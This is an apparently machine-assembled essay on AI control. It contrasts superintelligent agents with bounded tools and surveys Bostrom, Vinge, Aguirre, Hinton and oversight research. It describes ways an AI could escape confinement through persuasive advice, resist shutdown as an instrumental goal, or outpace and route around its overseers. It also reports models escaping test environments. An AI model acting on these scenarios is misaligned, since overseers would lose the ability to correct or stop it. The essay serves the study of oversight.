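# Superintelligence and bounded AI tools: what each means for human control

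## The two kinds of system and what control means

Human control of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is people's ability to set what it does, limit it, override it and stop it. How much control people keep depends a good deal on which kind of system they build. A superintelligence is a still hypothetical AI system that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In most discussions of the danger, it is an agent, meaning a system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions with little human involvement. Tool AI computes and reports, or acts within narrow limits, while people make the important decisions. It is usually also bounded, meaning that its designers have deliberately restricted its knowledge, range of tasks, freedom to act, planning or computing power.

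### One request, two systems

Suppose a medical charity wants a treatment for motor neurone disease and gives the job to a superintelligent agent with a budget and an internet connection. The agent reads all the research in an afternoon, develops a theory of the disease that no researcher holds, hires contract laboratories and buys computing time. Three weeks later the charity has a compound and a forty-page explanation. Its staff can read the explanation and watch whether the first patients improve, but they cannot tell whether it describes how the agent actually arrived at the compound, why the agent rejected better-known candidates, or what else it did with the money. They can refuse the compound, but they would be turning down a possible cure without being able to say why.

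The charity could instead use a bounded tool, a program that takes one protein, chosen by the charity's chemists, and a fixed library of 50,000 known compounds. It predicts how strongly each compound will bind to the protein and prints a ranked list with the data behind every score. It cannot place orders. A chemist strikes out three of the top twenty because they damage the liver, sends the other seventeen to the laboratory and learns within a month how good the predictions were. She may not know how the program arrives at a score, since a neural network can be as opaque in a tool as in an agent. But she knows what went in, what the program predicts and how to check the predictions.

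If the chemists picked the wrong protein, the tool's list is useless, and it will never include a treatment that depends on a molecule outside the library. The agent's compound may well be the better medicine. The example holds even if the agent is not hostile.

### Tools, agents and Bostrom's types

This sense of "tool" comes from *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), in which Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized a group that worked on the safety of advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

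Karnofsky then expressed the difference as a pair of instructions. A tool and an agent both first calculate which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given a data set *D*. The agent then executes *A*. The tool instead summarises the calculation for its user, including what *A* is, its likely intermediate effects, and which other actions scored well. The tool treats *D* as fixed, so if more data would improve the answer, it can recommend that people collect some. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery in the tool's final instruction, because it is only to display a result.

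As Karnofsky stated, the argument depends on programmers being able to separate a system's calculations from its actions. They can do this in ordinary software, but it is harder with trained neural networks. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, points out in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that developers do not tell such a system how to reach its goals, and that training produces an enormous set of numbers nobody can parse. People have argued since 2012 about whether a very capable tool would stay a tool.

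The philosopher Nick Bostrom made finer distinctions in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15* summarises. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly for very long-range objectives. A tool, in Bostrom's scheme, is a system that was not designed to pursue goals. Asked for a drug to treat motor neurone disease, an oracle would return a formula, while a genie would manufacture the drug and stop. A sovereign with the goal of ending the disease might still be working on it decades later, changing hospitals and research budgets as well as developing drugs. None of these terms implies a broad range of abilities, and Bostrom counts a pocket calculator as a very narrow superintelligent oracle.

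The types do not rank neatly by safety. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, an early paper on oracles, judges them strictly safer than general AIs but still "not particularly safe", because people who only read answers can be manipulated or come to depend on the machine. Bostrom also cautions that each type could more or less imitate the others. An oracle that can describe a plan in full is close to a genie if someone is willing to follow its instructions. A genie might preview its actions, but according to the reading-group guide, this probably wouldn't help much. The consequences of a large action do not fit into a short summary, and a machine that has misread its user's values cannot reliably pick which details to include.

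The guide suggests sorting systems on two scales instead, by how far they act on a set of preferences and by how much continuing say people have in what the systems do. That seems more useful than the names. The charity's ranking program scores low on preferences and high on human say. People can also use the scales to judge which way a proposed change, such as letting the program order its own laboratory tests, would move it.

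### From Good to Vinge

The worry about control is nearly as old as the computer. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 passage in which Alan Turing wondered where people would stand if a machine thought more intelligently than they do. Turing mentioned the off switch only in passing, saying that even if people could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", the species ought to feel greatly humbled.

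In *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine* (1965), the mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People would therefore rely on the machine for the method of controlling it, and would have to judge advice from a mind far better than their own.

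Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought Good had left out the disturbing part. Vinge (1993) wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He was arguing against a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler to confine superhuman machines physically or constrain them with built-in rules, and so use their results safely.

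Vinge argued against physical confinement with a thought experiment in which you are locked in your house, with a thin data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than you. Over some years of your own time, Vinge argued, you could surely devise "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. At that ratio, three years of your thinking would take about a minute and a half of the masters' time. Vinge also objected to built-in rules, because rules strict enough to be safe would leave a device clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and human competition would then favour the unrestricted one. Vinge simply assumed the factor of a million, and the thought experiment shows only that speed could defeat a guard, not how much speed it would take. The objection to rules has aged better because people can check both of its claims, that safety reduces ability and that buyers and governments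 will pay for ability.

Vinge's prisoner is faster than the reader but no wiser. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and thought superhumanity could involve more than speed, since a dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years would probably produce no human insight. But speed was enough for his argument about confinement. The case for worry depends on a large capability gap, meaning a difference in ability between the system and whoever oversees it, and doesn't require the popular idealisation of an all-knowing machine. Greater speed, many systems working together, or better thinking can each create such a gap, and Bostrom named a type of superintelligence for each.

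Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, made a related point through theology in a passage of *God & Golem, Inc.* that *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (2019) reproduces. A game between God and the Devil, who is God's creature, looks absurd if God is omnipotent and omniscient. If God is neither, the game is a real conflict, which the creator may lose. People building AI are creators who are neither omnipotent nor omniscient, and the AI does not need to be either to defeat them. Assuming an omniscient machine would weaken the case for concern, since it settles the result by definition. If the machine is limited, it is an open question how large a gap between its abilities and their own overseers can cope with, and on which tasks.

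### Control, oversight and alignment

Oversight means watching and judging what a system does so that people can find and correct errors. Regulations and company policies often use the word as if it meant control. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates the two mainly by timing. Control works before or during operation to prevent failures, while oversight mostly works afterwards, or at the level of policy, to detect and repair them.

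A fuel-injector pump runs too fast for human supervision, so engineers control it by working out the possible conditions in advance and building in limits. This works because the pump faces a small range of conditions. An auditor who reads the charity agent's purchase records but cannot freeze the account has oversight without control, and cannot stop the next bad purchase. Manheim and Homewood conclude that oversight can prevent harm only when there is also some means of control. They concede that the distinction between the two depends on where one draws the system's boundary. An inspector at the end of a production line can be seen as overseeing the machinery or as part of a larger controlled system.

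Alignment, the match between what a system aims at and what people want, is different from control. An aligned agent might cure the disease as the charity hoped and still be impossible to stop. A chess program that aims only at checkmate is under control if someone can close the window. Aguirre's essay *Control Inversion* (2025) stresses this distinction on the grounds that people often confuse the two.

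Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control differently, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They treat alignment as one requirement of control, along with the ability to set and reset goals, a working control loop, and enough capacity to deal with obstacles. On this definition, control is over how things turn out for people, and they can lose it to AI far below superintelligence through disruption alone, without any machine taking charge.

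The narrower sense of control, control of the system itself, is easier to use when comparing two kinds of machine, but it misses cases that the broader sense covers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that keeps the authority to shut a system down, and a working off switch, but has no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards.

### Five elements and a loop

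*Control Inversion* breaks "meaningful human control" into five elements: comprehensibility, goal modification, behavioural boundaries, decision override and emergency shutdown. In the charity's case, comprehensibility would mean the staff can follow what the agent is doing and why. Goal modification would let them change its goal halfway through, for example from curing the disease to slowing it. A behavioural boundary might rule out any test on patients without approval, whatever the agent's plan. Decision override would let the staff cancel one laboratory order and leave the rest in place, and emergency shutdown would let them halt everything.

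The ranking program meets most of these easily because it does nothing between one request and the next. Its comprehensibility is doubtful, but the chemist's laboratory tests partly make up for what she cannot see. Aguirre considers the full set essentially unattainable for superintelligence, partly because of its speed, which the essay illustrates with a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of the company's pace. The essay allows a narrow exception for formally verified systems, whose behaviour engineers have proved mathematically, if developers extend them slowly and with extreme care.

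Some of the five elements are more basic than others. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses only three human capabilities: comprehension of how a system works and what it will do, instruction in what it should do, and control. It defines control as the ability to keep or regain command of a situation even when comprehension and instruction have failed. Its example is pulling the plug, which overrides every other instruction. Shutdown can therefore work, in principle, on a machine that nobody understands, as long as someone notices when it is needed.

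It therefore helps to think of control as a loop. People observe what a system does, understand what they have seen, judge whether it is acceptable, and intervene if it is not; then they observe again. Chin and colleagues describe a similar cycle of sensing, decision-making and intervention. This report splits their decision-making stage into understanding and judging because supervision often fails before anyone reaches a judgement. Manheim and Homewood find this in John Boyd's military version of the loop, "observe, orient, decide, act". They note that nearly all the complexity lies in orienting, and that the familiar failures of human supervision, such as losing awareness of the situation, largely occur at that stage.

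At the charity, people can observe the tool by reading its list, but they need instruments to observe the agent, because its orders, contracts and computations happen in many places at once. A chemist can understand the list, while the agent's theory of the disease might take years of study, if people can learn it at all. Even a committee that understands a plan may be unable to judge whether it is good, because it may not know what the plan would do to patients in ten years. Intervening is trivial with a program that cannot act, but hard with an agent whose contractors have already started work.

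A person can be in this loop and contribute nothing. Manheim and Homewood describe people whose job is to approve a result that the computer has already settled, which gives an automated process the appearance of human oversight. Control also doesn't require a person to approve every action. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that limited permissions, automated monitoring and rehearsed emergency procedures can provide much of the control, as long as people can still restrain the system when conditions change. Where control does depend on human intervention, the paper says people need enough information, a workable way to stop the system, and enough time. A week-long review by the charity's staff is quick enough for a ranking program, which waits for them, but an agent that places a thousand orders that week will have finished most of what they are reviewing.

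## What it would mean for an AI to see humans as primitive

Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, often explains superintelligence by comparing people with animals. At a festival in Tenerife in October 2026, he warned that machines might understand things that human brains cannot, just as rats will never understand prime numbers. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), he also said that people believe they are more intelligent than chickens and so don't think chickens deserve rights.

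The remark about rats concerns only ability. The remark about chickens adds a low opinion of the weaker animal and a decision to give its interests little weight. An AI could "see humans as primitive" in any of these senses. It might simply be much faster and more capable than people, it might rate human judgement so poorly that it discounts what people tell it, or it might give little weight to what happens to them.

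An AI could be more capable than humans without having a low opinion of them, and it could have a low opinion of their abilities and still care about them. A chess program can beat every human player without having any opinion of them. A parent has a low opinion of a two-year-old's judgement about traffic but cares about the child more than almost anything else. Hinton hopes for the same combination in AI. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that he wrote, on a slide for a talk in Toronto, of AI that wants humans to be happy and "to realize their full but rather limited potential".

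An AI's low opinion of human judgement may even be correct. If the medical charity's agent predicts the effects of drugs better than the chemists do, it has good reason to discount their predictions. But that gives it no reason to discount what they tell it about the charity's purpose or the risks they will accept for patients, because those are theirs to decide.

The difference in ability is enough to cause problems for oversight, even when the AI is loyal. Aguirre asks readers to imagine being a newborn artificial general intelligence (AGI) that is loyal to its creator, a potted fern. The fern has left detailed notes, and the AGI can ask it one question a week, so the AGI has to make most decisions alone. Aguirre concludes that the fern has no meaningful control, however good the AGI's intentions. The fern observes almost nothing and can give input only once a week.

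A fern is an extreme case, though, because unlike people, it cannot read a report or build a measuring instrument. The comparison shows that loyalty does not produce control when the gap is large enough, but it does not show how large the gap must be before control starts to fail.

### Gorillas, chimpanzees and mice

The most common comparison is with other apes, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the gorilla problem. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines a version about chimpanzees. According to this argument, humans now control the fate of chimpanzees mainly because humans are more intelligent, not stronger. If chimpanzees had been able to choose whether to build humans, they should have been careful, and by the same reasoning people should be careful about building something more intelligent than themselves.

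The comparison shows that a species can lose control of its future to a more intelligent one that bears it no ill will. People who clear a forest for farmland need not dislike the apes in it. The comparison is weaker evidence that intelligence determines which species has control. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. A single human without education or tools would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, which suggests that accumulated culture and technology explain a good part of human power.

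Carlsmith's more important objection is that people will control many aspects of the process that produces AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans. People choose the training data and the objectives, and they can test one version before building the next. Carlsmith leaves open whether this control will be good enough to get the outcomes people want, and he remained worried. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%.

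### Ants that could give orders

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow managed to align humans with their interests. The alignment succeeds only if the humans do what the ants want, as defined by the ants' own concepts. People usually hope for the same from AI, since they want to specify what matters and not just trust a superintelligence to look after them. Conitzer then writes short memoirs in the voices of humans who live under different alignment schemes.

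Under one scheme, the humans do only jobs that ants understand, such as building bridges for the colony and spearing anteaters. They never study disease, so when a sickness kills the colonies, the humans don't know what to do. Under another scheme, the humans feel deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater near a colony, and they choose their own methods. They set up anteater farms and release the animals beside the colonies to spear them, and sometimes an anteater eats many ants first. Conitzer's ants could not have foreseen the farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards. Writers on AI, by contrast, often describe failures like this as if people could see them coming, as when they treat it as obvious that an AI with the goal of making paperclips would turn everything into paperclips.

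Tighter rules prevent the farms but also stop the humans from treating the ants' diseases. If the humans are allowed to study anything but act only in the old ways, they can identify the fungus killing the ants but do nothing about it. If they are allowed only to pass on information, they can tell the ants where food and predators are but cannot explain infectious disease. If they are allowed to take only actions that an ant would recognise, they can lead infected ants away from the colony but cannot use an antifungal.

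Looser rules allow the medicine, but the ants cannot follow what the humans are doing. In one memoir the ant hill is sacred, and the humans may change almost anything else. They fill other planets with laboratories for protecting ants on Earth, and they are working on a way to move the Earth to safety as the sun ages. In the last memoir a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides to accelerate some ants to nearly the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop, although its members disagree. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question is meaningful, because ants that could understand these options would have to be different from real ants.

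The memoirs leave out disobedience and ill will, so the remaining difficulty comes entirely from the gap in understanding. Either the ants' concepts limit what the humans may do, and the ants lose the most valuable help, or the humans end up deciding what is good for ants. The charity faces a milder version of this choice, between a ranking program with a fixed library of compounds and an agent whose theory of the disease nobody on the staff can check.

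How far this applies to people depends on whether anything important lies permanently beyond human understanding. Ants will never understand what a fungus is, however many generations pass. Conitzer considers the possibility that the gap between people and superintelligence would be much smaller, so that a very talented person could just about follow it on one topic after a lifetime of study. People could then still contribute usefully to decisions. He is not persuaded, and points to quantum physics, which has resisted intuitive understanding for a century. That seems weak evidence, because physicists without an intuitive picture of quantum mechanics still predict its results very accurately and build working devices with it, and an overseer may not need more than that. Conitzer finds it more realistic that people would face AI that is vastly superior in some respects, such as speed or engineering,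 but still inferior in others.

### Harm without contempt

Conitzer assumes that the humans are loyal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed two theses about what to expect from a superintelligence whose loyalty we cannot assume.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent could apply this skill even to a goal as odd as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

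Bostrom argues that even a sufficiently intelligent agent that discovered what is morally right might not act on it. David Hume thought that beliefs never lead to action without some desire. Even if moral facts motivate anyone who fully grasps them, an agent could be superb at planning and lack the faculty needed to grasp them. The orthogonality thesis is only about which agents are possible. It does not imply that every combination of intelligence and goals is equally likely or, as Bostrom notes, that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a goal that respects people.

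*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects this separation of intelligence from values as highly unrealistic. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, and its intelligence involves values from the start. This is a fair reason to doubt that real minds have arbitrary goals, but it gives little reason to expect those goals to favour people, since a tiger's intelligence also involves values and they don't favour us.

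Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that certain intermediate goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. The charity's agent cannot finish its cure if somebody switches it off in the second week, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it places no value on its own existence. Stephen Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains that programmers don't have to put these goals in, because they follow from acting rationally towards some other goal.

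A modest final goal does not remove the problem. An agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to check the count, if it had no better use for those resources. Bostrom also describes an agent that only calculates the decimals of pi. It could calculate more of them with more matter and energy, and for its purposes people are possible threats and certainly physical resources. It might cooperate with people while that produced more decimals, and destroy them once destroying them would produce more. It could do this without thinking people stupid or contemptible, as long as it had the power to act and a goal that did not include them.

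The philosophers J. Dmitri Gallow and David Thorstad have questioned whether anyone has shown that agents tend to seek power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to make the claim that they do precise. He imagines an agent with randomly generated final goals and treats power, roughly, as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes. If one option offers everything another does and more, the agent is at least as likely to choose the wider one. But Tarsney also proves that no such measure of power can rank every pair of options.

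A case with four possible outcomes shows why. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves each of the others at 1/6. An easily pleased agent, which assigns a utility of 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth, has an expected utility of 1 from A and 5/6 from B. An agent that is hard to please, which assigns 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest, has an expected utility of 1/3 from A and 1/2 from B. Someone who does not know which kind of agent it is cannot predict its choice by asking which option gives more power.

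The uncertainty mostly disappears when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Agents with most final goals would be tempted to seek such power unless trying meant giving up a great deal or their prospects were already very good. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict little in a world where many powerful parties limit each other's power. The argument is therefore strongest for a superintelligence far ahead of everyone else, and much weaker for a moderately capable agent. Tarsney does not argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. Developers shape those goals, so a good deal depends on how well they do it.

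### Hinton's mother and baby

If intelligence does not bring care with it, developers would have to supply the care. In August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, Hinton proposed that they build "maternal instincts" into AI. He expected efforts to keep AI submissive to fail, because systems much smarter than people would find ways around them. Egan, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, reports that he compared such systems to an adult bribing a three-year-old with candy. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, quotes him as saying that smart AI systems will quickly develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control, which resembles instrumental convergence. Hinton called a mother and her baby the only model people have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

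Hinton also expects the instinct to last. In Tenerife he argued that a mother may long to sleep while her baby cries, but would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. An AI able to rewrite its own code would keep its instinct to care for the same reason. This argument applies Bostrom's point about agents protecting their final goals to a kind goal. But an AI that cares about people in a slightly wrong way would have the same reason to resist correction.

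"Controlling" is too strong a word for what a baby does. Its crying can affect what its mother does next, but only because she already cares, and she works out how to respond. The baby cannot change her aims or overrule her. In the terms used here, Hinton is proposing alignment in place of control, and he is fairly open about it. "We are the babies, and the AI is the mother", he said, as Zhao (2025) reports. Babies also eventually catch up with their mothers, but people could not expect to catch up with a superintelligence.

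The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected to giving up that much. She told CNN that Hinton had framed the matter wrongly and that nobody should have to give up their dignity, and she called for AI that preserves human agency. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, preferred collaborative relationships between people and AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described the proposal as a simplified version of his own. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that LeCun wants systems that can only pursue set objectives within hard-wired guardrails, including empathy and subservience to humans. Hinton, however, thinks that subservience cannot last.

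Even an AI with the right instincts might leave people with little say. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) discusses the writer Brian Christian's observation that carers often act against a person's immediate wishes for that person's own good. Good carers also try to make the person more independent. An AI that pleased people without making them more independent could leave them as what Russell calls passengers on a cruise ship run by machines.

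TechCentral.ie cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who doubts that machines can have maternal care because in humans it depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. A machine could at best simulate caring, and it might stop if its incentives changed. Whether the caring is real matters less for control than whether it lasts, which researchers can at least test in small systems.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) does this in a toy world, with the AI as the child. A "mother" network trains a "child" network to look after simulated people who get thirsty, while the child can also earn rewards from its own task. Balogh proves that if a learner's objective and inputs do not depend on what happens to the other person, it will learn exactly the same behaviour whichever events count as harm, so care has to come from outside the learner's own objective. Balogh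 also finds that if care only scales down the value of a harmful action, the learner will still choose that action when the reward is large enough, whereas a veto that removes harmful actions from the options works however large the reward is.

Balogh's networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes when the veto was in place and limits on later learning protected it. But his guarantees require the designer to describe in advance everything that matters about each situation, which took 27 categories in the water world. Balogh did not measure whether the child was more capable than its mother, and he has no general result on whether it would choose to keep the veto. Hinton's proposal concerns those cases. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that researchers have no reliable way to make a superintelligence consistently put human safety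 first.

### Whether people are projecting themselves onto machines

Sceptics think people are projecting their own behaviour onto AI when they imagine it seeing humans as primitive. Humans compete for rank and have dominated other species, so they imagine that a cleverer machine would dominate them. An essayist in the magazine Persuasion traces the idea to science fiction and calls it preposterous that AI systems would develop their own goals and decide that humanity is a nuisance to exterminate.

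This is a persuasive criticism of the idea that AI would despise people. Hinton's remark about chickens describes a human habit, which an intelligent machine need not share. Bostrom would agree, since his paper opens with a warning against anthropomorphism. He borrows the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of old magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress, as though a giant insect would share the artist's taste in women. The same criticism applies to hopeful predictions, such as the prediction that a superintelligence will be kind because wise people often are.

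Instrumental convergence doesn't rely on human-like drives, so the criticism doesn't refute it. Bostrom compares it to filing a tax return. Nobody has a drive to file one, but most people have a reason to, because getting into trouble would interfere with their other goals. An AI doesn't have to invent its own goals either, since an ordinary goal from its users can give it such reasons.

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped their test environments and hacked into other systems. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Ben Goertzel, who said the models were "not evil" but "amoral". Goertzel thought they were only trying to complete their goals and did not know they were cheating. If he is right, the models caused harm without contempt for humans, and the incidents are not evidence that AI systems seek power over humanity.

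The *Persuasion* essayist also argues that intelligence is a subjective judgement, more like beauty than a measurable quantity, so it makes little sense to talk about machines exceeding it. Carlsmith accepts that intelligence has many dimensions but thinks it can still be compared, just as people judge houses on many dimensions and still prefer a mansion to a shack. In any case, an overseer's difficulty comes from particular tasks. If the charity's agent places a thousand orders a week and the staff can check fifty, they will miss most of its mistakes, even if nobody can say whether it is more intelligent than they are.

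## Why a large gap in ability weakens oversight

Suppose the medical charity's agent places a thousand orders in a week, ten of them bad, and the staff check fifty at random. The sample will contain at least one bad order about 40% of the time. If the staff recognise only half of the bad orders they check, their chance of finding at least one falls to about 22%.

Overseers must be able to see a problem and also recognise it as one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that they need the authority and skill to act, and an available action that would help. A large gap in ability can undermine all of these.

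### How each step fails

Volume is probably the easiest problem to reduce, because an automated monitor can read all thousand orders. But the monitor flags only the kinds of patterns its makers designed it to detect, and some problems do not appear in any single order. Twelve laboratories might each receive a harmless request, while the twelve results together amount to a trial that the charity had ruled out. People cannot easily catch what the monitor misses, because they are bad at watching long, uneventful streams of activity. Fortune (2026) reported in June that many corporate leaders, as they hand more tasks to AI agents well short of superintelligence, are starting to face jobs where they cannot keep a human in the loop.

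A system gets harder to understand as its reasons come to depend on more facts and steps than a person can hold in mind. Developers can add software that explains the system, but *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes a "control paradox" in which each tool people add to control a system makes the whole more complicated. A regulator who receives a model with an explanation program must also judge whether the explanations are right.

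Plans are hardest to judge when their effects take years to appear or have many causes, so that nobody can test the results directly. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which overseers gather evidence until they have enough to justify stepping in. This works badly if good plans look nearly as strange as bad ones. Suppose one plan in a hundred is bad, and the charity's staff find 40% of the bad plans alarming but also 30% of the good ones. Then only about one alarm in 75 will be for a bad plan. Staff who act on every alarm will stop a great deal of useful work, but waiting for stronger evidence will mean missing most of the harm.

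Intervention can also come too late. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines two standard emergency measures. A kill switch shuts a system down when certain events occur, but someone has to foresee and specify those events, which is often impossible when an agent works in new situations. A rollback returns the system to an earlier safe state, but there may be no such state to return to once the agent has sent money or a laboratory has dosed a patient.

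European law relies on overseers being able to do all of this. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can monitor them, interpret their output and stop them safely. Gardhouse and colleagues think the requirement rests on a naive assumption that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and can stop or reverse its actions. They also find that the organisations using these systems have no clear duty to implement the providers' oversight measures. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

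### The slowed-down chief executive

Aguirre's *Control Inversion* uses a thought experiment to show how much damage a difference in speed can do. The chief executive of a growing company experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of everyone else there. Her eight-hour day covers 400 company hours, or fifty working days. Her staff do more than three days' work during a half-hour meeting, and a project that takes them twenty working days takes about three of her hours.

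Suppose an ordinary company brings its chief executive ten decisions a day. A company that works 50 times as fast would bring her 500, leaving her less than a minute for each. *Keep the Future Human* uses a factor of 100 instead, which means the company does a hundred days' work in each of her working days and she has less than half a minute per decision.

If she delegated, as real chief executives do, the staff would have to decide which matters deserve her attention. They would have good reasons to keep the list short, because every question they send her stops their work for days. Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, in his newsletter *Import AI 435* (2025), describes a company that develops well-meaning ways to bypass its boss until the company holds most of the power to act. Nobody has to rebel for this to happen. The staff might agree that small contracts don't need her signature,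 then that renewals of large ones don't either, and each rule would be sensible.

The story doesn't mention that she could make the company wait. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that mandatory approvals disproportionately slow the most intelligent agents. These agents spend little time on fruitless searches, so waiting makes up a larger share of the time they need. In the paper's simulation, adding approval steps substantially reduced the advantage of higher intelligence.

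Suppose a human team needs ninety days of thinking and ten days of laboratory tests to finish a project. An agent that thinks fifty times faster still needs the ten days of tests, so it finishes in 11.8 days, about eight and a half times as fast. If both must also wait ten days for approval, the human team takes 110 days and the agent takes 21.8, so the agent is only about five times as fast.

A ten-day wait for approval deals well with the problem of speed, at least for work that has to pass through a laboratory or bank that people control. It is less useful for work done entirely inside computers, unless the approval step is technically impossible to skip. The wait also helps only if the reviewers can reach a sound judgement in ten days. Aguirre's chief executive could, because her employees are people like her and she would understand any of their decisions given enough time.

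### The fern and General Motors

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre compares a person controlling a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors, which a fern could not do even with more time. He argues that the word "control" would not apply even if the company's bylaws included "do what the fern wants", because the two differ so much in speed and range of action.

The staff could look after the fern very well, since it needs only water, light and soil. But those needs would determine almost none of General Motors' decisions, such as whether to close a factory or which battery to buy. People would make all those decisions on other grounds, and the fern could not find out. Aguirre adds that they might soon repeal the bylaw. He connects the example to Ashby's law, a result in cybernetics about how varied a controller's responses have to be.

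Aguirre extends the fern analogy to object to a plan popular among AI companies, in which each generation of AI aligns the next. The fern charms a first-grader, who writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up through a college graduate and a manager to the head of General Motors. Each handover might seem to work, but the company would end up doing what the fern wants only to the extent that its chief executive, board and shareholders happened to care about children and ferns.

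In this chain, instructions travel up, but nobody checks the work that comes back. Proposals for scalable oversight, which aims to let weaker supervisors judge the work of stronger systems, would have each pupil check the next one's work. Researchers can then measure how much is lost at each step, which they cannot determine from a comparison with a fern.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

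Someone may be able to predict what a more intelligent system will achieve but not how it will do so. Yudkowsky calls this "Vingean" uncertainty, after Vernor Vinge. Vinge recalled that when he tried to write a story about something like a human with amplified intelligence, the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that nobody could write that story.

Anyone who writes a program to play chess better than people gives up the ability to predict its moves unaided, according to *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on the reference site Arbital. The entry uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. If you knew exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well as it does by making the same moves. A reader commenting on the entry pointed out that a person could work through the program's calculations on paper, but this would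 take far longer than any game, so an overseer would gain nothing from it.

Deep Blue's programmers still knew that it would try to win and, as it improved, that it would probably succeed. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* shows that this is real knowledge by introducing a second player called RandomBlue. On every turn, you estimate how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using your probabilities. You therefore assign the same probabilities to either player's next move, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

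When RandomBlue makes a move you didn't expect, it has probably blundered, but when Deep Blue does, it has probably seen something you missed. This matters for oversight because people normally catch mistakes by noticing that something looks wrong. If the charity's agent is a better scientist than anyone on the staff, a strange choice of compound is weak evidence of a mistake and might be the best idea in the project. Whether the staff should welcome it depends on whether the agent shares their aims, just as a brilliant move by Deep Blue is good for its programmers and bad for Kasparov.

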